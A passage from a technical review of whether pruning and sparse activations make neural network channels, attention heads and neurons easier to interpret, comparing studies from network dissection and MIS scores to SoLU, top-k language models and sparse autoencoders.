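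Yet the network was using the colour filters. Abbasi-Asl and Yu report that most of the classes hurt by pruning have distinctive colours, such as the fire salamander, the lorikeet (a bright parrot) and the spiny lobster. The filters looked redundant because the method scores them by average accuracy. This result fits the rare-feature argument better than the idea that pruning only removes duplicates. Someone inspecting the pruned network to learn how it recognises a salamander would find fewer of the relevant filters.

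For some purposes this may not matter. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025), Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues used the same method on AlexNet features that predict brain activity in people watching films. They report that compressed models predicted the activity about as well as uncompressed ones and gave a more stable picture of what each small region of the visual cortex responds to.

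### Attention heads in a translation model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put a hard-concrete gate on each attention head in a transformer that translates from English, and trained the gates with a penalty. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has six layers of eight heads. The researchers started from a fully trained model and trained only the encoder and its gates, so that the decoder, which writes the translation, could not take over the work of heads that were switched off.

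On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25 points.

Before pruning, they had looked for heads with a recognisable role, based on the word to which each head gives its largest attention weight.

- A positional head chooses the word at one fixed relative position, in practice the previous or the next word, at least 90% of the time.
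- A syntactic head chooses a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as the object of a verb. It has to do this at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common relative position. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective did not qualify, with 74% against 72%.
- The rare-word head, in the first layer, favours the least common words in the sentence. In the subtitle model it chose the rarest word in 66% of the sentences tested, and one of the two rarest in 83%.

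All these roles were still present when the subtitle model had 17 heads left. With further pruning, positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. In the more heavily pruned models, positional heads also began to track grammatical relations, so a role could remain after the head that originally performed it was removed.

In another experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads in the encoder and decoder. With 69 heads removed, the model had a BLEU score of 29.62, against 29.6 for the full model. A model with the same arrangement of heads, trained from scratch, scored 29.47. With only 26 heads left, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41. Liu, Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that for most pruned image classifiers, small networks trained from scratch caught up if they trained for long enough. Voita and colleagues infer that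 heads are less likely to learn important roles in a small model trained from scratch. The pruned models also had the advantage of starting from a fully trained one.

### The same gates in a summarisation model

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the method to a transformer that summarises news articles, and their results agree only in part. When they removed 34 of 64 heads, the model's score for word overlap with human summaries fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. Every head that attended to neighbouring words remained, making up almost half of those left. But the heads that specialised in parts of speech became less specialised, and the head that most clearly picked out place names was removed.

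The place-name head was easy to interpret, but it was not necessary for the model's performance. Deleting it alone made no significant difference to the summaries, and a second model, identical except for its random starting weights, scored about as well without ever developing such a head. Deleting almost any other single head from the original model also made no significant difference. After pruning, deleting any one of six heads did make a difference, and most of those six were strongly positional. Ablation was therefore more informative in the pruned model, because fewer heads could compensate for a deleted one.

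Baan and colleagues also tried to make the heads themselves sparser. A normal attention head gives every word some weight, so they replaced the function that computes the weights with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The heads then specialised more sharply, and more of them affected the summaries when deleted. Yet the gates removed 43 of the 64 heads, including most of those specialised in grammar or meaning, with a score of 38.45. Making the heads' attention easier to read had therefore not made the heads more useful. Of the encoder heads that remained, the one most specialised in grammar attended almost entirely to the word "the".

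The share of heads that a model can lose also varies with the task. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) trained L0 gates on general language models that translate by following examples in the prompt, and could mask only about 10% of the heads.

### Selective filters and specialised heads

Mehta and colleagues found that selective filters disappear, while Voita and colleagues found that specialised heads survive. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. A selective filter is active on few inputs, whereas a positional head does one narrow job for nearly every word in every sentence. Syntactic and rare-word heads are also in constant use, since most sentences have a subject and every sentence has a rarest word. A gate penalty tends to keep parts that are used this often.

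The mechanism that Mehta and colleagues describe could not easily start in an attention head, because a head has no ReLU to block its gradient. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it passes on some information for every word and can get a gradient from every sentence.

Redundancy explains the loss of the place-name head better than rarity does. When Baan and colleagues deleted the head, other heads compensated for it. Names of people, places and other entities make up about a tenth of the words in the news articles, so they are not rare.

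Each head in the translation model also outputs 64 numbers per word, but the analysis of roles covers only which words the head attends to, not what it copies from them. A deleted head could have carried several rare, unidentified features, and nobody could tell which ones from a drop of 0.15 BLEU.

### A comparison with random removal

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) studied language models that recite their training text, and compared using trained gates to remove attention heads with removing heads at random. They tested GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, and two Pythia models with 1,024 each. They trained only the gates and kept the models' weights fixed. Unlike hard-concrete gates, each gate is either 0 or 1 when the model runs, and training treats it as a smooth sigmoid to compute gradients. The gates' loss is any increase in the model's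 prediction error on Wikipedia articles plus a penalty on open gates.

A passage counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 word fragments, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The table compares removing the heads selected by the gates with removing the same number at random, averaged over five random choices. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts Wikipedia text not used to train the gates, so lower is better.

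| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | none | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| | 729, by gates | 9.16 | 473 |
| | 729, at random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | none | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| | 396, by gates | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| | 396, at random | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | none | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| | 374, by gates | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| | 374, at random | 17.20 | 4,751 |

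In the random rows, removing heads at random cut recitation by a similar amount, so the drop in recitation doesn't show that the gates selected the heads that store memorised text. The gates did select heads that could be removed without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads.

Recitation is also easy to disrupt. The full model recites every test passage perfectly, so pruning can only lower the count. If each of a passage's 32 fragments had a 95% chance of being right after pruning, only 19% of the passages would still be recited perfectly. The test of general ability uses the same kind of text that was used to train the gates, so it could have missed the loss of other rare knowledge. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they did not test factual recall.

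The random control counts for GPT-2-XL look unreliable. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the gates on a different benchmark and removed only 558 heads from the model, yet the random counts are exactly the same as in the first experiment at all three passage lengths tested. At least one set is probably a mistake. The counts for the Pythia models differ between the experiments.

Voita and colleagues report no such control for the roles that survived, and some of those roles could easily have survived by chance. Suppose four of the 48 encoder heads track the same grammatical relation. If random removal left 17 heads, at least one of the four would remain about 84% of the time. A role that belongs to a single head, like the rare-word role, would remain 35% of the time, so its survival is somewhat better evidence that the penalty preserves it. Roles can also move between heads during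 finetuning, so a fair control would involve removing heads at random, finetuning the model in the same way and checking for the roles again. If positional heads reappeared, their presence after pruning would show that small translation models need them, but not that the penalty had selected the heads worth keeping.

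## Scores of single channels before and after pruning

Abbasi-Asl and Yu grouped filters by eye, and Voita and colleagues looked for roles they had defined in advance. Comparing a whole network before and after pruning requires a score that a computer can calculate for every channel. Two groups have made this comparison on image classifiers, using different scores, and neither found that pruning makes single channels easier to interpret.

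### How network dissection scores a channel

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and Broden, a set of images whose labels cover 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The calculation for each channel has five steps.

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's feature map.
2. Find the threshold T that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps. With 60,000 images and a 7 × 7 map there are 2.94 million positions, and the channel exceeds T at 14,700 of them.
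3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the gaps by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach T. These pixels form the mask.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the label by the number that lie in at least one of them, adding up both numbers over all images before dividing.
5. Give the channel the concept with the highest ratio, and count the channel as interpretable if the ratio is above a cut-off.

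If M is the mask and L the label, the ratio is

Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The table works it out for one channel and the concept "dog" on three images.

| Image | Pixels in mask | Pixels labelled "dog" | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog, channel active | 60 | 200 | 40 | 220 |
| A dog, channel inactive | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A cat, channel active | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 40 | 360 |

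The ratio is 40/360, or 0.11. On the first image alone it would be 0.18, but the missed dog and the false alarm on the cat lower it.

Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04, and Frankle and Bau later used 0.05. Changing the cut-off changes how many channels qualify, but Bau and colleagues found that it hardly affects how networks rank against each other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the original paper doesn't explain its choice. Both values are low. If the mask and the label each cover 1,000 pixels and overlap on 96, the score is 96/1,904, or just over 0.05, so a channel can count as a dog detector even when more than 90% of its strongest activations are on something else. The number of interpretable channels could therefore stay the same while the channels became more polysemantic.

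Two checks suggest that the scores still measure something real. For the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters who looked at the strongest activations accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. Bau and colleagues also rotated that layer's 256 channels at random, which mixes the channels but keeps all the information in the layer, and the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. In this network, at least, concepts tended to line up with single channels, as expected from the argument about a privileged basis.

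The score does not depend on how strong a channel is. Shrinking a channel's γ from 0.8 to 0.008 shrinks the activations and the threshold together, so the mask stays the same. Because every channel gets a mask of about the same size, the score also does not reflect how often a channel is active, which Mehta and colleagues measured with selectivity.

### ResNet-50 with most of its weights removed

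Frankle and Bau used network dissection on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They removed individual weights, so their results concern weight sparsity. In each round they deleted 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to the values they had early in training, and retrained the network. The paper describes the deleted weights as those with the highest magnitudes, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the methods it cites delete those with the smallest. Eight rounds leave 16.8% of the weights, and ten leave 10.7%. They scored 2,048 channels in the last part of the network, where channels tend to match objects and scenes, and ran the experiment from three random starts.

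In all three runs, the numbers of interpretable channels and distinct concepts held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy also matched the original network's down to 16.8% and was one percentage point lower at 10%. Frankle and Bau conclude, as Hypothesis A states, that the weights a network can lose without losing accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability. They also note that pruning did not improve interpretability, contrary to Hypothesis B. In the one run they broke down by type of concept, scenes and objects fluctuated more than simpler concepts and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning.

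Although the total held steady, individual channels changed. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the channels that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. About 56% of the originally interpretable channels therefore kept their concept, so almost half of any labels assigned before pruning would no longer hold.

Pruning may not have caused all of this turnover, since each round also retrained the network almost from the beginning. Frankle and Bau report no control in which they reset and retrained the full network without pruning it. Of the two percentages, the 70% is better evidence that channels keep their roles. If 60% of all channels were interpretable, about 60% of the originally interpretable ones would still be interpretable even if every channel had taken on a new role at random. A channel is much less likely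 to match the same concept again by chance, because there are hundreds of possible concepts.

Frankle and Bau warn that the experiment cannot show what happens under channel sparsity, because every channel stayed in the network throughout. They also leave open whether ordinary finetuning would give the same result. Finetuning keeps the trained weights and changes them only a little, which might preserve the old concepts better or might prevent the smaller network from learning new ones.

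### Counts, shares and averages

When every network has 2,048 channels, the number of interpretable channels and their share rise and fall together. This no longer holds once pruning removes whole channels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 channels are interpretable and cover 100 concepts, with three channels for each. Every interpretable channel has an overlap score of 0.10, and every other channel has a score of 0.02. The table shows what happens when pruning removes half the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

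| Channels removed | Interpretable | Share | Distinct concepts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 30% | 100 | 0.044 |
| 500 uninterpretable | 300 | 60% | 100 | 0.068 |
| 500 at random | 150 | 30% | about 88 | 0.044 |
| 200 duplicate detectors, 300 uninterpretable | 100 | 20% | 100 | 0.036 |

Removing only uninterpretable channels doubles the share of interpretable ones, as in the earlier 100-channel example. Random removal leaves the share at 30% but removes half the interpretable channels. The last row shows what an L0 penalty might produce, since it tends to remove duplicate channels. The share falls to 20%, but every concept still has a channel.

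A higher share of interpretable channels helps someone who inspects channels one at a time, because they waste fewer inspections, but it is not evidence that the penalty made any channel clearer. Frankle and Bau avoid this problem by reporting both the number of interpretable channels and the number of distinct concepts among a fixed set of channels.

When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, the layer gained both interpretable channels and distinct concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. This suggests that pruning could remove more than half the channels of a very wide layer but few of its concepts, whereas a narrow layer would soon lose concepts too. The evidence is indirect because they trained each network separately instead of pruning a wide one, and because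 the widened networks lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers.

### GoogLeNet and a score without labels

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed whole channels. They pruned GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, in three ways. Unstructured pruning deleted single weights, structured pruning deleted whole filters, and a method they call connection sparsity cut layers off from some of their input channels. After 50 epochs of retraining, some of the pruned networks were as accurate as the full one. A network with 60% of its weights removed by connection sparsity reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for an unpruned GoogLeNet trained for another 50 epochs.

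The channels were scored with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS). *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced it as the Machine Interpretability Score. The score imitates a test in which a person sees one set of images that activate a channel strongly, E⁺, and another set that activate it weakly, E⁻. The person must then pick which of two new images activates the channel more.

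Zimmermann and colleagues replace the participant with a program that rates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and the images in a set E. If q⁺ is the new image that activates the channel strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly, the program computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

A large D means each new image looks like the set it belongs with. A sigmoid turns D into the probability of a correct choice, and the MIS is the average of this probability over 20 such tests. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

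For example, if q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45, then D = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the probability is about 0.92. This calculation divides D by 0.16, a constant that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to the results of human tests. Their formula multiplies D by the constant, but that would limit scores to at most 0.66, below the averages of 0.80 to 0.91 that they report.

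Across single channels, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with the human tests it replaces, close to the highest value that the noise in the human results allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the easiest and hardest channels in two networks, then tested those channels on people, who did much better on the easy ones.

Von Rad and Seuffert found a correlation of 0.092 between a network's average MIS and the share of its weights pruned, and concluded there was no significant relationship. The pruning rate would account for less than 1% of the variation in the scores. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which also scores neurons in pruned vision transformers, likewise reports that earlier studies of pruned image classifiers found single units no easier to interpret.

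This is weaker evidence about channel sparsity than it may seem, because one correlation covers all three kinds of pruning, with and without retraining. If deleting filters raised the score and deleting single weights lowered it, the two effects could cancel out. GoogLeNet may also have had little room to improve, since it ranked highest of the 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues scored. The result is also an average over channels, so, like the last column of the table above, it can rise because low-scoring channels are gone. Zimmermann and colleagues leave out channels with constant activation, but von Rad and Seuffert don't say how they treated deleted channels.

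### High scores in networks that cannot classify

Some of the pruned GoogLeNets had an accuracy of about 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes, but still had a high MIS. Von Rad and Seuffert consider these results compatible. A channel that separates images by colour is easy to predict, even if the network cannot tell a dog from a lorry.

Results from Zimmermann and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tracked a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training. Before training, its average MIS was above chance and its channels depended heavily on colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then fell while accuracy kept rising. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Among the 835 models, the more accurate ones also tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

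The MIS therefore measures how alike a channel's preferred images look. That helps predict when the channel will activate, but a crude channel can score higher than a sophisticated one. If pruning damaged a network so that a channel that had responded to dogs' faces now responded to brown patches, its score might go up. A higher MIS after pruning would need support from another measure to show that the network had become easier to understand.

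Von Rad and Seuffert found that GoogLeNet's output units scored low in every model, which raises a further doubt about the score. Each output corresponds to one class, and the images that activate it most should nearly all show that class, so it ought to score very well. In the three pruned models they examined more closely, an output's score was also almost uncorrelated with the network's accuracy on its class. Zimmermann and colleagues had left the last layer out of their comparison of models, so the score may be weak only in that layer.

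### Networks trained with gates

Neither experiment on pruned classifiers used gates trained with a sparsity penalty. No published study seems to score single channels before and after Network Slimming, or after training with hard-concrete gates. *Dirichlet Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2020), which ranks a layer's channels by importance, compares pictures of their feature maps. In a VGG network, the important channels showed the object more clearly, but in the small network LeNet, nearly every channel showed it. The paper gives no scores and leaves a more rigorous test to future work.

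The nearest evidence comes from gates that open and close depending on the image. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, added such gates to two ImageNet classifiers and trained them with an L1 penalty. Their interpretability score is the share of Broden images on which a filter overlaps with its best concept by more than 0.01, which differs from the network dissection score. The average score rose in all eight layers they tested, four in each network.

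| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Smallest rise in score | Largest rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 71.51% | 0.063 to 0.064 | 0.045 to 0.067 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 67.62% | 0.021 to 0.027 | 0.053 to 0.106 |

The penalty may not have caused the improvement, because training also included two other losses. One encourages the network to open gates that indicate the image's class, and the other makes each filter's activity match its gate. Li and colleagues tested the losses separately on ResNet-56 with CIFAR-10. With the L1 penalty alone, 59.6% of the filters were off for every image and only 0.2% switched on and off between images. With all three losses, 35.2% were always off and 30.3% switched. The penalty alone produced ordinary channel sparsity, and the filters became selective once the class-based loss was added. Li and colleagues report no concept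 scores for the network trained with the penalty alone, so their results don't show how a gate penalty by itself affects the scores of the remaining channels.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave each filter in the last convolutional layer a separate gate for every class. During part of training, the gates for an image's correct class multiply the filters, and an L1 penalty closes most of the gates. Each filter must keep at least one gate fully open, so the penalty can limit a filter to a few classes but cannot switch it off. The finished network runs without the gates.

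The score is the mutual information between a filter's activation and its best class, which measures how much the activation reveals about whether an image belongs to that class. On CIFAR-10 the average score rose from 0.112 to 0.160, and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 91.9%. On ImageNet the score rose from 0.551 to 0.626, but accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the network depended on these filters. When they removed the filters assigned to aeroplanes, the network could no longer recognise aeroplanes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters most active on them. This test gives evidence of what the filters do, which overlap scores can't. But the training used class labels to tie filters to classes, so the result doesn't show that a penalty without labels would make filters clearer.

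A direct test of a gate penalty would score the same network design trained with and without the penalty, then score it again after pruning. Both versions would need batch normalisation, because Bau and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet markedly reduced the number of concepts its channels matched. The scoring would have to leave out closed channels, because a channel with constant output has no strongest activations to compare with a label. As with accuracy, the comparison should also include a network trained from scratch at the pruned widths.

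## Experiments with models trained for sparse activations

According to the rotation argument, activation sparsity should do the most to make single channels interpretable. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, and most made activations sparse by changing the network's design rather than by adding a penalty to the loss.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of transformers. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by a share that depends on the inputs of all the neurons in the layer:

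SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The shares add up to 1, so neurons with large inputs leave little for the rest. The table gives an example for a layer of four neurons, where length is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Inputs | Length | Outputs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 5.83 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 | 2.69 |

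A feature that uses one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while an equally strong feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. The function therefore favors features that line up with neurons, although it rarely makes an activation exactly zero.

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss in performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, a step that subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

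Three of the paper's authors then judged neurons from models of five sizes. For each size, they saw 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, usually reading 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

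In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, that 9-point gain is about one standard error and could be due to chance, but gains of about 25 points at four model sizes are very unlikely to be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the largest model gained less. They suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater cannot recognise in two minutes.

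SoLU may not account for all of the improvement, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two each accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

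### Features in the weak activations

The layer normalisation that restored performance may also have allowed superposition to return. Layer normalisation ignores the scale of its input, so activations of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 0, 0) both become (1, 1, −1, −1). If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature and no stronger feature is present, the normalisation enlarges it again before it reaches the next layer. The raters looked at activations from before this step, where such a feature produces only small values.

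One author looked for these traces in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and covered one neuron, and the author knew which examples were which when sorting them. SoLU also stopped reducing performance once the normalisation could enlarge small activations, which fits this account. But the normalisation could also have made training easier, which is why Elhage and colleagues first added it.

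"Softmax Linear Units" concludes that SoLU makes some features easier to read and probably makes others harder to find. The researchers later added that they had become more pessimistic about their ratings, because a neuron's strongest activations may all have one meaning while its weaker ones have several, especially when the design favours clean strong activations. The 60% of neurons rated interpretable therefore have a clear main meaning, but some may have others.

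### Why a channel can serve two concepts without superposition

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can use a combination of neurons, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Their explanation starts from a toy model. Suppose there are four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never mixed, and each is always followed by its own word. The model has one neuron and must predict the next word only from whether that neuron is on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the word after A correctly, but for the other texts it has three equally likely words to choose from. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always has two equally likely words to choose from.

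The table gives the average loss for each arrangement. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic loss normally used to train language models. The last column uses the sum of the squared differences between each word's predicted probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others.

| Neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.75 |
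| A | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the neuron with two meanings. The neuron is either on or off, which gives the most information about the text when it is on for half of it. If A made up half of all text and the other kinds a sixth each, the best neuron would respond to A alone, with a loss of 0.55 against 0.61 for A and B together. Squared error is the same for both arrangements in the table, so Bricken and colleagues do not apply this objection to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error. For language models, they conclude that sparse activations cannot guarantee one meaning per neuron.

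The argument depends on a shortage of neurons. If there are three neurons and at most one is active at a time, A, B and C can each have their own, and D can be represented by all three being off. The loss is then zero, so sharing neurons would not reduce it further. The objection is therefore strongest when the layer is narrow and the text is varied.

The argument also applies more to a cap on the number of active neurons than to a penalty for each use. In the toy model, a neuron for A alone is active a quarter of the time, and a neuron for both A and B is active half the time. With a penalty of λ per use, their total losses are 0.82 + 0.25λ and 0.69 + 0.5λ. The neuron for A alone is therefore better when λ is above about 0.52, until about 2.25, where leaving the neuron unused gives a lower loss. A penalty in this range can give the neuron a single meaning, but it makes the model's predictions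 worse. A real neuron might also avoid the penalty by rescaling, as a gate can.

### Language models with top-k layers

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. Each MLP layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

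A language model was used to score 100 randomly chosen neurons. It described each neuron after reading the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that do not. Half of the passages belonged in each group, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
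| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Top-k, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The last two rows have the same width, so the limit on activations accounts for the 0.2 difference between them. Making a dense model eight times wider raised the score by only 0.06. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to predict text equally well.

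This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings, because all but eight activations are exactly zero and cannot carry faint features. The scoring still favours strong activations, since it samples active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. All the models also share one random seed. The result does not refute Bricken and colleagues, because children's stories probably contain far fewer features than general text. Korznikov and colleagues say that most of their neurons track surface patterns, the states of characters, and simple story conventions. Training a layer of the same width on more varied text would be a harder test.

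They also used the sparse model to study how neurons take on several meanings. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. For each dense neuron, roughly 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of its association with the sparse layer. One dense neuron combined four unrelated roles, including predicting parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

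This fits Frankle and Bau's Hypothesis C, that a smaller network has to compress its concepts. But the imitation was narrower than the original and also lacked its limit on activations. A dense layer of 8,192 neurons, trained in the same way, would show how much of the mixing came from the smaller width.

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied top-k selection to the vector that runs through the transformer, rather than to the MLP neurons, and kept 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in all but the last two layers. Rotation can mix features freely in this vector, so sparsity should make the most difference here.

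Token entropy measures how widely a coordinate's average activation spreads over the vocabulary. It was about 9.4 in the first layers of an ordinary 24-layer model and between 6 and 7 throughout the sparse layers. If the logarithm is natural, these values correspond to an even spread over about 12,000 of the 32,000 vocabulary items in the ordinary model's first layers and about 700 in the sparse layers.

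Lower entropy does not necessarily mean a clearer concept, because 700 unrelated items give the same value as 700 related ones. The second measure, semantic entropy, does not settle this because it measures how much the similarities between a coordinate's preferred items vary, rather than how high they are. A set of equally dissimilar items would therefore score as well as a set of synonyms. Semantic entropy also fell, from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7.

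Their interventions are more convincing. Raising a coordinate that responded to "work" turned the opening of a fairy tale into text about a power plant and a challenging project, and raising one for numbers produced a jumble of number words. Takahashi and colleagues chose these coordinates by hand from those with low semantic entropy, so the examples show that some coordinates have a usable meaning but not how many. Sparsity also made the models much worse on some tests. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33% in the largest model, although the paper describes performance as largely unharmed.

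### Mixture-of-experts models

Some large language models already use a form of activation sparsity to reduce computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many separate MLPs called experts, and a router sends each word fragment to only a few of them. The other experts are inactive for that fragment, so activations are sparse in blocks.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations, to compare experts with ordinary MLPs. The experts were less polysemantic, and the sparsity of a model's design explained this better than its total parameter count. Whole experts also tended to specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks, so they can serve as units of explanation larger than a neuron. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence than the equal-width comparison by Korznikov and colleagues,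 because finished models can differ in other ways too.

Routing does not limit how many neurons are active inside a chosen expert. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, 2025) therefore also made activations sparse within each expert, and changed the router to prefer the experts with the sparsest activations. They report performance comparable to dense models and much better interpretability on both chess and ordinary text.

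### Dead units and unreadable units

By contrast, Roy and colleagues see a fundamental limit to sparsification. When they made an autoencoder's activations sparser, 34% to 91% of the units died, depending on the method and on whether the images showed grey shapes or coloured scenes. They call this loss of units an "interpretability collapse".

A dead unit differs from an unreadable one because it leaves nothing to explain. Finding dead units also doesn't reveal whether the remaining units are clear. Roy and colleagues measured clarity separately, counting a unit as specialised if its activation had a mutual information above 0.5 with one of the factors that generated the images, such as the shape of an object or the colour of a wall. The table compares these counts with the number of live units for the coloured scenes.

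| Coloured scenes | Live units | Specialised units | Share of live units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 500 | 7,799 | 905 | 11.6% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 3,056 | 328 | 10.7% |
| L1 penalty | 770 | 86 | 11.2% |

The number of specialised units fell sharply, but they made up about the same share of the live units in each autoencoder.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of specialised units for the grey shapes. One table gives 1,188 at k = 50. Another gives 1,188 at k = 500 and 328 at k = 50. The figure for the coloured scenes is also 328, with the same margin of error. The second table is probably wrong, because the paper's account of further training at k = 50 also starts from 1,188. If so, the paper has no count for the grey shapes at k = 500, and therefore no evidence that the number of specialised units for these shapes fell as k decreased.

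The further training shows that the number of dead units and the clarity of the rest can change separately. It revived few dead units, but the number of specialised units fell by 54% on the grey shapes and rose by 82% on the coloured scenes.

There are other reasons to doubt that the limit is fundamental. The images are synthetic and vary in only five or six ways, so an autoencoder with 8,192 units has many more than it needs, and its reconstruction error stayed stable while units died. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of dead units changed when they improved their method of reviving them. They expect more units to die on more complex data, but *Beyond the Hard Budget* reports fewer dead units on real photographs. Its ordinary top-k autoencoders, with 8,192 units and only 32 active at a time, had between 0 and 196 dead units, at most 2.4%. This count includes only units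 that are never active on the test images, while Roy and colleagues include any unit active on fewer than 0.1% of them. Even so, the limit disappears with other data and training methods, so it is not fundamental.

An experiment on a small language model tests more directly whether the death of many units changes how interpretable the rest are. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a squared penalty on the weights of a top-k autoencoder, which reduced its live units from 16,384 to 1,699. They sampled 300 live units from each version and asked a language model to explain them. The valid explanations predicted activations about as well in both versions.

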